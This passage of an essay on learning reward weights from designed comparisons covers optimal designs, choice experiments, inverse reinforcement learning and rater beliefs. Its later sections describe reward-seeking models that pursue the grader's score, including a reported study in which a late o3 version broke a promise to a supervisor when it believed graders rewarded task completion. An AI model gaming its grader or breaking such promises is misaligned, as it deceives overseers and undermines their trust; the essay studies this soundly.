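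However, $p_i$ depends on the weights, which the developer doesn't know yet. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) uses the standard term "locally optimal" for a design that is best only for particular values of the unknown parameters. For example, a pair with $d$ points of silent relief on one side and $d$ points of unfounded report on the other provides $d^2p(1-p)$ units of information about $w_1-w_2$. For a fixed $d$, the pair is most informative when raters split evenly. But if the developer can also choose $d$, increasing it adds information, even though the split becomes less even, until the reward gap reaches about 2.4, where 92 per cent of raters agree. The best contrast is therefore six points if $w_1-w_2$ is 0.4, and three points if it is 0.8.

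A small pilot study can supply a rough guess. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* uses another common solution, which is to assume that both options in every pair are equally likely to be chosen. The information then depends only on how the two options' features differ, which the developer knows.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimality to the last-layer weights of reward models for language models. It adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the information matrix to keep the determinant above zero. A normal prior centred on zero would add the same term, so a positive determinant does not show that the ratings alone can identify the weights. If relief and report vary together in every candidate pair, no selection criterion can find pairs that show how much each contributes to the ratings.

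### Experiments with people

Economists construct options in this way when markets don't supply the variation they need. Jobs with convenient hours may also pay well, for example, because employers offer both to the workers they most want. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Mas and Pallais therefore asked applicants for call-centre jobs to choose between two versions of the same job and varied the wages at random. On average, applicants would give up 20 per cent of their wages to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice, and 8 per cent for the option to work from home.

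Such figures are ratios of weights. If a convenient schedule has a weight of $w_s$ and each extra dollar an hour has a weight of $w_m$, a worker would give up at most $w_s/w_m$ dollars an hour for the schedule. The ratio stays the same if careless answers shrink both weights by the same factor, so economists can compare it across groups that differ in how consistently they choose.

The best-known choice experiment about moral values is the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues described it in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The scenarios varied nine features:

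- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly people
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving.

In real accidents, many of these features would occur together. Elderly pedestrians may be less fit, for instance, and passengers may be richer than pedestrians. Because the website combined the features by design, Awad and colleagues could estimate each feature's effect separately. They used the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes, averaged over the values of the other features.

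The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Young characters had a 49-percentage-point higher chance of survival than elderly ones, which corresponds to being spared in about three of every four direct choices between the two. Records of real crashes could not have yielded this number, although answers on a website may not reveal what people value.

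An average effect of this kind depends on the choice of scenarios as well as on the feature's weight. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same weight on age changes the probability less when one side already has a large advantage, such as five lives against one. If the designers had included more such scenarios, the average effect of age would have been smaller even with identical values.

### How many settings are enough?

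A learner can also watch what people do in different environments instead of asking them questions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many environments it takes to recover an agent's reward. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, somewhat less. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that $x$ is at least eleven steps away and $y$ at most four. If the agent then goes to $y$, it must value $y$.

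Amin and Singh distinguish between two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity never goes away. As with comparisons, a learner cannot detect a constant added to every reward. It also cannot infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states lead to the same best behaviour in every environment. An agent that is indifferent between all states could behave in any way, so no behaviour can rule out indifference. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in the environments the learner has seen but not in others, so new environments can remove it.

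Their main theorem concerns an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed set of $d$ states. On a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the experimenter can find the value of every state to within $\varepsilon$ with a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. The method works as follows:

1. Pair off the states, and let the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other member of the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best state remains. A similar tournament finds the worst.
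2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $q$ and to the worst state otherwise.
3. If the agent stays, the state is worth at least $q$, so raise $q$ in the next environment. If it gambles, lower $q$. Each environment halves the remaining range for all the states at once.

With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 27 environments, ten for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. On the ward, the best state might be relief with a report and the worst might be neither. If relief has a weight of 0.6 and the report 0.2, relief without a report has a value of 0.75 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. An optimal chooser would give it up for a gamble between the best and worst states only if the chance of the best were above 75 per cent.

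The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, and the experimenter must see what it would do in every state, including states it never reaches. The agent's reward must depend only on the state and stay the same when the environment changes. The experimenter must also be free to make any action lead to any state, an assumption that Amin and Singh call unrealistic.

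The number of environments is logarithmic, but the number of choices is not. In the example, each of the seven rounds of gambles reveals almost 1,000 decisions, and the whole procedure uses about 9,000. People who answer one question at a time would have to make all of these decisions, so for a given accuracy the human effort grows in proportion to the number of states.

Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an experimenter with a limited set of environments. The rule picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards, whatever the agent does, and repeats the calculation after each result. They tested an approximate version on a ten-by-ten maze in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error was above 5 even in the best of many attempts. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule,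 the largest error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

### Choosing the next question

Comparisons can also be used to narrow a range. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) construct hypothetical pairs from scratch. On the ward, suppose the weights are non-negative and only their ratio matters, so they can be scaled to add up to one. The hospital first asks whether one point of silent relief is better than one point of unfounded report. If it is, the weight on relief is above 0.5. The next question compares one point of silent relief with three points of unfounded report, which would be equally good if the weight on relief were 0.75. Each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth.

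For $n$ features, Shi and Knox obtain an upper bound on the number of questions proportional to $n\log\kappa$, where $\kappa$ increases with $n$ and the required precision. They did not test the method with people, and it assumes consistent answers. If a tired rater gave one wrong answer, the procedure would permanently exclude the true weights.

Methods based on information gain allow for such mistakes. The developer keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most:

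$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose the hospital considers weights of (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) equally likely. A choice between full relief with a report and neither provides no information, because both sets of weights give the first option a 92 per cent chance of being picked. A choice between silent relief and nothing provides about 0.04 bits. A choice between silent relief and an unfounded report provides about 0.22 bits, and if the rater picks silent relief, the probability of the first set of weights rises from 50 to 77 per cent. A question is informative when the rival weights predict different answers. If every set of weights predicts an even split, the answer is completely unpredictable but provides no information about the weights.

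Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, use information gain to choose comparisons from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. In some of their six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and becomes still when the agent stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. Their method, IMPEC, picks the attempt whose place in a ranking would reveal the most about the reward, collects enough comparisons to place it, and infers its relation to every other attempt in the ranking.

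IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In the task with a strip of lava, it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. But each task had only five runs, and only one of the p-values against ordinary preference learning was below 0.05 (they ranged from 0.01 to 0.37). In a further test with 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning six times, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082). Information gain without the ranking also failed six times. These results are weak evidence for the method. The data also already contained some exceptions, such as attempts by an almost random agent that stopped in the wrong place. Choosing questions well can make more use of such exceptions only if the data contains them.

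### Changing the setting

A method has to change the setting as well as the question to create exceptions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) does this for demonstrations. In one task, an expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the expert visits only that goal, and the learner never discovers the other two. The method searches for the maze in which the learner's best current plan would lose the most reward, averaged over the reward functions that remain possible. In effect, it targets only the ambiguities that would lead to bad decisions.

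The learner had located all three goals after three chosen mazes with two demonstrations in each. Three random mazes were not enough, and one of those shown had no route to a goal. In a larger maze with continuous movement, further demonstrations in the same maze hardly helped, while demonstrations in newly chosen mazes brought steady improvement until about the 25th. But random variation did as well as chosen variation in two of three simulated walking and swimming tasks, so careful selection is not always worth the computation it requires.

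Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, combine changes of setting with preference questions. Their method finds settings in which rival weights recommend different behaviour, and it builds each question in five steps:

1. Draw many possible sets of weights from the current distribution and keep a few that differ greatly from each other.
2. Propose a setting, such as a new arrangement of objects on a table.
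3. For each set of weights, work out the behaviour that would be best in that setting if those weights were correct.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these behaviours, and keep the best pair.
5. Repeat with other settings, using the results so far to decide which to try, and show a person the most informative pair found.

On the ward, one set of weights might count only the patient's relief and another only the relief she reports. If she always reports exactly what she feels, both sets favor the same care, so asking a person to compare the options they favor can't show which set is more accurate. If she is easily coaxed into reporting relief, the first set favors an hour of care and the second an hour of coaxing, and the person's choice between them shows which set is closer to their values.

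Tung and colleagues first tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for planning a delivery route. A method that asked about small variations on its current best guess levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the changes of setting or the rival weights made CRED slower or less accurate. Random routes in random settings did about as well as CRED in the delivery task, but people found them hard to judge.

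The user study had 25 participants, who answered six questions per task with each method.

| Median result | CRED | Random behaviour in random settings | Variations on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy over random settings was statistically significant for delivery but not for the table task. The researchers told participants which preferences to express, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. This gave the researchers a true reward to compare with, but it means the study measured how well CRED recovers assigned preferences over known features. People with their own preferences may be less consistent and may care about something other than those features.

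### Pairs of texts that differ in one attribute

For language models, a rewritten answer can serve the same purpose as a designed record. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, generate such answers on a large scale with a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

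Crome also adds ties. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question, to which both are equally useless, and trains the reward model to score them equally. If the gap between their scores is $\Delta$, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero. The answers still differ in length, format and style, so this discourages the reward model from scoring those features for their own sake. Nobody has to list the misleading features in advance.

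Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known correct choices. The table gives accuracy for one type of model built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Category | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
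| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

With a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same base, Crome's average accuracy was 2 points higher than RRM's, but its accuracy on difficult chat was 3.3 points lower.

Choosing among many answers is a more demanding test of a reward model, because the answer it scores highest tends to be one it overrates. When each reward model picked the best of four answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28 per cent of cases and the standard model's in 14 per cent, and judged the rest equal. With 32 answers, it preferred Crome's pick in 45 per cent of cases and the standard model's in 22 per cent, so Crome's lead grew with the number of answers. However, GPT-4 may share some of the biases of the language model that wrote the training pairs.

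As with the invented records in Hwang and colleagues' method, no person judges the rewritten answers. The language model selects the attributes that count, so the pairs encode its prior assumptions about what matters. If a hospital used Crome and the language model listed relief but not being heard, the reward model would learn that reports are worthless, and no rater would have had a chance to object.

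The same applies to ties that a developer declares. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove for a simple class of models that adding ties reduces reliance on irrelevant features. In the ward's linear model, a tie between two records that differ only by three points in reported relief amounts to the equation $3w_2 = 0$. The tie is evidence that the report has no value in itself if raters really are evenly split on that pair, but if the developer only assumes that they would be, the tie puts that conclusion into the model by assumption. A comment on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* makes the related point that a tie is only as good as the judgement that the two answers are equally good.

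*Selective Tie Learning* points out that training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both answers equally, so it proposes choosing the ties whose answers the model scores most differently. In one test, a language model recommended hotels after training on data in which irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated with quality. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy was 92.1 per cent with 500 ties chosen this way, compared with 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, then checks whether the reward model switches to preferring the other answer.

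### Why a system's own behaviour is not enough

A developer who lets the system act and adds records of its behaviour to the training data may still need to construct examples, as an experiment with a simple video game shows. Small human figures flee across the screen from left to right, and the player has to get them past obstacles. One key makes the leading figure drill through an obstacle. Another makes it explode, which clears the way but kills it and anyone nearby. Each time a figure escapes, a yellow score bar grows. After an explosion, a large yellow frowning face covers the bar to warn the player.

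The system learned a reward from recordings of good play, in which the bar grew at every escape. The learned reward responded strongly to the bar and even more strongly to the yellow face. An agent that maximised this reward blew up the figures one after another.

To correct this, the system took the frames that scored highest in the agent's own runs, labelled them as low reward and learned the reward again. An agent trained on the new reward drilled instead of exploding, so the correction appeared to have worked. But a later replication used edited frames to test what the learned reward responded to. When the bar grew and nobody escaped, the response was 0.58 before the correction and 0.60 after. When a figure escaped and the bar stayed still, the response was close to zero both times. Varying the number of corrective frames from 0 to 720 made no real difference.

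More runs could not have separated the two features, because the game moves the bar at every escape, whatever the strategy. The replication then added as few as 40 edited frames, labelled as high reward, in which a figure escaped while the bar stayed still. The response to such escapes rose above zero, and the response to the bar alone fell from 0.52 to 0.19, even though no frame of the bar alone was labelled as low reward.

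Records of a system's behaviour can sometimes separate features. If the hospital's assistant coaxed patients into reporting relief they didn't feel, and raters judged those afternoons, a linear model with two features could recover both weights. A neural network could instead learn to treat coaxing as a special case, just as the game's reward learned to reject the yellow face, and still give no credit for relief that patients don't report. An assistant searching for high learned scores will find reports without relief, but it is unlikely to produce the missing examples of relief without a report, because the learned reward scores them too low.

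## What designed comparisons can fail to reveal

The hospital's comparison of silent relief with an unfounded report gave a weight of 0.6 for relief and 0.2 for the report. To treat these as the intended weights, the hospital has to assume five things:

1. A record can change one feature without the other and still make sense.
2. Raters judge the record as described, without adding details that affect their choice.
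3. A feature has the same weight in every case.
4. Raters have a settled preference about the new case.
5. The developer knows which features matter.

Any of these can be false, and hiring more raters would not reveal it.

### Combinations that make little sense

A patient's relief can vary independently of the relief she reports, but some features cannot be separated in this way. Whether her report is true depends entirely on how much relief she felt and how much she reported, so two records that match on both cannot differ in whether the report is true.

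Other combinations are possible but so strange that raters may not take them seriously. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of a Western European democracy that applies Sharia law in criminal trials. The more features a record specifies, the more likely it is that two of them clash. A record with ten features contains 45 pairs. If each pair had a 5 per cent chance of clashing, independently of the others, only about one record in ten would contain no clash. Researchers can discard the implausible records, but the features will then be correlated again in those that remain.

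### What raters fill in

When a record describes a patient whose pain eased and who told nobody, a rater may wonder whether she kept quiet because the staff had been ignoring her. Suppose raters put the chance of this at 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the patient who reported relief she didn't feel, and being ignored lowers a record's value by 1.5 points. The reward gap between the two records falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and 65 per cent of raters choose silent relief instead of 77 per cent. The hospital would calculate weights of 0.5 and 0.3.

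Assigning records to raters at random doesn't prevent this, because the record itself prompts the inference. The comparison needs what Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence: changing the description of one feature must leave people's beliefs about the background unchanged. If $Z$ is the version of the description that person $i$ reads and $B_i$ is what that person believes about the background, the condition is

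$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

This is a form of the exclusion condition for instrumental variables. The description is an instrument for raters' beliefs about relief, and the condition fails if the description also changes their beliefs about the staff.

Dafoe and colleagues predict that people will fill gaps using what they know about which features usually occur together. If so, the raters' beliefs will reintroduce the correlation that a developer removed from the records.

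In a 2015 survey experiment, 3,080 Americans read about an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. The description presented the country as either a democracy or a non-democracy. Participants also answered ten questions about the country's background ten years earlier, including its wealth, religion and trade. With the basic description, average answers to all ten questions differed between the two versions. People who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country with ties to the United States.

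Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies, each of which has a counterpart on the ward.

| Remedy | In the democracy experiment | Effect on background beliefs | Counterpart on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract encouragement | Tell people that the scenario is not about a specific country | Differences remained similar | Tell raters not to picture a particular patient |
| Covariate control | Describe the country's trade, alliances and military strength | Smaller differences on these facts and closely related ones | State that nurses visited the patient every hour |
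| Embedded natural experiment | Let the country's government depend on whether its president survives a shooting | Much smaller differences on most facts | Let a random fault delete half of the patients' messages |

Covariate control can widen the differences in what people assume about other features. Dafoe and colleagues note that democracy and a Muslim majority have a stronger negative correlation in the Middle East than in the world as a whole. Telling people that the country is in the Middle East would therefore increase the difference between what they assume about religion in a democracy and in a non-democracy.

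A natural experiment can also change the question people answer. People might feel sympathy for a president who survives a shooting, whatever they think of democracy. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wrote another version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and got a similar estimate. In the ward example, a patient whose message disappears has still tried to speak, so raters would be judging whether it matters that somebody hears her, not whether it matters that she reports her relief.

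These violations don't always change the conclusion. In the democracy experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy under every design, and the natural experiment gave a slightly larger effect than the others. But a developer who wants to know the size of a weight, not just its sign, needs to know how much raters are inferring beyond what they are told. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about facts that the feature could not have affected. The hospital could ask raters how the staff had treated each patient the week before. If the answers differ between the records, raters are inferring something that the hospital did not intend.

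### Correcting for what raters believe

A developer can also let raters' beliefs differ and account for the difference. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knows this can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping, instead of mistaking it for evidence that they value a hand in front of a ball.

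In their model, an outcome has actual features $\lambda$, the rater believes that it has features $\epsilon$, and the same weights apply to both:

$$\text{value} = w_1\lambda_1 + w_2\lambda_2, \qquad \text{rating} = w_1\epsilon_1 + w_2\epsilon_2$$

Suppose the hospital's raters watch videos and, when relief and report differ, guess that the true relief lies halfway between them. They see silent relief as (1.5, 0) when it is really (3, 0), and an unfounded report as (1.5, 3) when it is really (0, 3). The believed relief is the same in both, so the rating gap is $-3w_2 = -0.6$, and only 35 per cent choose silent relief. If the hospital assumed that the raters believed the recorded values, it would conclude that $3(w_1-w_2) = -0.6$ and calculate weights of 0.3 for relief and 0.5 for the report. It would recover the correct weights of 0.6 and 0.2 if it knew what the raters believed.

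If raters trust every report completely, they believe that relief equals report in every record, so all the believed records are multiples of (1, 1). The choices then again determine only the sum of the weights, even if the actual records contain every combination of relief and report. Lang and Forré prove the general version of this result. The ambiguity about value disappears if the raters' beliefs span the combinations of features that can actually occur, in the same sense that comparisons must span the feature space.

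Finding out what raters believe is difficult. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model these beliefs exactly, since developers don't have a list of the features people think in. They prove that a more flexible model can replace the true one, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical, so it does not show whether those representations would be good enough. On the ward, it might be simpler to ask raters how much relief they think each patient felt.

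### Weights that change with the case

Philosophers have long used designed comparisons to find out what matters morally. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels questioned the view that a doctor may let a patient die but may never kill one. He described two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. Smith drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones enters the bathroom planning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push the child's head back under if necessary.

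Motive, intention and outcome are the same in both cases, which differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

Shelly Kagan objected in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that this conclusion depends on an assumption about how moral considerations combine. If the value of an act is a sum with one term for each feature, a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases has zero weight in every case. But features may combine in other ways, so killing might matter in most cases and still make no difference when the motive is already as bad as Smith's.

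Invented values for four acts show how this could happen.

| | Lets one person die | Kills one person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts out of greed | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Acts to save five others | −1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

A researcher who tests only the acts of greed finds that raters split evenly, and gives killing a weight of zero. In the other row, about 82 per cent of raters would prefer letting die. Let $k$ be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and let $g$ be 1 for greed and 0 for saving others. The table then corresponds to

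$$r = -1 - 1.5k - 2g + 1.5kg$$

The last term is an interaction. It cancels the weight on killing when the motive is greed.

A full factorial design includes both rows, so it detects the difference between them, which a single contrast misses. With 100 choices in each row, the difference between 50 and 82 per cent would be about five times its standard error. Averaging over scenarios, as the Moral Machine did, doesn't solve the problem, because the average difference here is −0.75, which is wrong in both rows.

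Rachels can reasonably reply that anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, but not in the bath case, ought to explain what cancels the difference there. Otherwise, they could dismiss any counterexample to the claim that a feature matters morally. This demand seems fair in a philosophical argument, but it does not help a developer who needs to know how raters will judge the next case.

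Factorial designs also test only for interactions among the features they vary, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly as features are added. Ten two-level features have 45 interactions between pairs and 120 among triples. A developer who allowed for interactions of every size would have to estimate 1,023 quantities to describe 1,024 records, which amounts to learning the value of each record separately. To predict anything about records that raters haven't judged, the developer has to assume that most interactions are negligible.

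### Preferences that people construct when asked

Even a complete design can reveal a preference only if raters already have one. Psychologists have found many cases in which people seem to construct a preference when asked. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people one bet with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a lower chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second.

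Preferences that people form only when asked can still look orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy each of several goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median were willing to pay 57 to 107 per cent more than the rest, yet both groups agreed about which goods were worth more. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found much weaker effects in 2012, so the size of the influence is uncertain. But the original result shows why consistent choices don't prove that a preference existed before the question.

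Moral opinions can be flexible. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), had people fill in a survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two of their answers. When people went back over the survey, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

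*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) gives a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar cases in particular. Children learn what happiness is from examples, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. In these examples, satisfaction with life and pleasant emotion occur together, so the examples don't settle which of them the word refers to. In surveys, Scandinavian countries come first on satisfaction and Latin American countries on pleasant emotion. People asked whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier will still have an opinion, but it may depend on accidents in how they learned the word.

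Alexander applies the same argument to morality. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based views agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but in extreme cases they recommend completely different futures. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stops and then go to opposite ends of the region. Someone who has only travelled on the shared part has no reason to know which line they are on. They may even want to follow all the moral views at once, and so find every extreme future repugnant.

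If he is right, a designed comparison can replace collinearity in the developer's data with collinearity in the rater's own experience. A rater who has never seen relief and report differ has learned how much each matters from examples as uninformative as the hospital's. Cases where the two differ become more common when a system searches over many options. If two features are jointly normal with any correlation below 1, the chance that the same option ranks first on both falls towards zero as the number of options grows.

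### Can reflection settle the unfamiliar cases?

A rater may revise their first reaction after reflection. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people can move back and forth between general principles and judgements about cases, revising both until they fit together. On this view, an unfamiliar case has an answer that people can find by reflection, even if nobody had it in mind beforehand.

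The online discussion of Alexander's essay contains an argument for this. A reader asked how people could feel disgust at both extreme futures if they had no underlying moral view that those futures violated. Another reader, gjm, replied that the disgust might be an instinctive reaction that comes before moral judgement. For example, people may object more strongly to killing cute animals, then decide on reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. gjm added that careful reflection on some cases might produce no judgement at all.

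Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) that the order and wording of moral puzzles influenced professional philosophers as much as other academics. Making participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case, did not reduce the influence. This does not refute Rawls, because the experiment covered only a few puzzles and months of argument might do more than a short delay. But it suggests that asking raters to think carefully is not enough to remove these effects.

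The hospital can check how settled its raters' views are by changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. Suppose 77 per cent of raters choose silent relief when it is listed first and 60 per cent when it is listed second. The first figure implies weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on the two features, and the second implies about 0.47 and 0.33. If the difference persists after raters have discussed the case and heard from patients who kept quiet about their pain, no single pair of weights describes what they value.

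Reflection will probably succeed for relief and report, because many people have looked after someone who hid their pain. Alexander's argument is stronger for outcomes that nobody has experienced, such as a drug that removes all pain and any wish to speak.

### A feature that every example shares

Features that the developer never lists act as omitted variables in ordinary data. A designed pair gives some protection against this, because two records that are identical except for relief and report also match on every unlisted feature. But the developer can't learn from the pair what those unlisted features are worth.

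One feature is easy to list and still impossible to separate by choosing examples. Suppose the hospital trains its assistant by trial and error. The assistant acts, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The grader may be a person, a reward model or an automatic test. Let $x_3(e)$ be the score that the grader gives to example $e$, and let $y(e)$ be the score that training uses. Then

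$$x_3(e) = y(e) \quad \text{for every training example } e$$

One assistant might aim to relieve pain, while another aims to do whatever the grader will score highly. They behave identically whenever the grader scores relief correctly. The hospital can add an example of silent relief, but the example affects training only if it is scored, and the second assistant aims for that score. If the grader makes a mistake, training favours the second assistant. If the hospital then corrects the score, both assistants earn the same reward again.

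This problem arises only for systems that can form beliefs about how others will score them. A simple reward model has no such beliefs, but a language model trained on text about AI training can have them.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they change those beliefs by training two copies of the model on thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents describe a world where graders prefer one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Any difference in behaviour between the two copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

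An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference. It failed because a model told that graders like a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. Putting the two parties' preferences in conflict rules out this explanation for the model's behaviour.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured graders, perhaps because the original model already did.

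They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The documents described harmless preferences about code, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with graders against every other party. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

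Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes graders reward honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
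| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed graders valued honesty. A developer who saw only that result might think the model valued honesty for its own sake.

The increase over training was clear in some kinds of task and uncertain in others, and Højmark and colleagues apply their conclusions only to the kinds they tested. The effect may also depend on the model. RLVR is a common form of training that rewards answers a program can check, and the developers of the open model Olmo 3 published versions from before and after it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

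### Why varied training may not help

If the hospital adds cases in which patients stay silent, training will correct an assistant that pursues reports, but an assistant that pursues the score itself will do well in the new cases too.

In experiments on small language models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that traits correlated with reward become more common and traits negatively correlated with it become rarer. A trait that never shows up in any action cannot spread, however useful it would be. Correctly anticipating the grader correlates with reward in every kind of task, while most habits correlate with it only in some.

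*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

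A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose training makes 100 updates, and each one multiplies the strength of every strategy that earned the reward by 1.1. Each habit suits only one kind of task and starts out 1,000 times stronger than reward-seeking. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies gain from every update and the ratio stays at 1,000. If there are ten kinds, each habit gains from ten updates and becomes 2.6 times stronger. Reward-seeking gains from all 100 and becomes about 13,800 times stronger, which leaves it about five times as strong as each habit.

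But doing what people want also works everywhere. If every score is right, it gains as much as reward-seeking does, and variety does not change the ratio between them. The ratio then depends on where they started, much as a prior determines the split between relief and report. Reward-seeking may start with an advantage because it is a simple aim, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the same reasoning makes several related aims plausible. Mistaken scores can add to this advantage. If 20 of the 100 updates reward something only a reward-seeker would do, reward-seeking gains a further factor of 6.7 over doing what people want.

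### Changing the rating process

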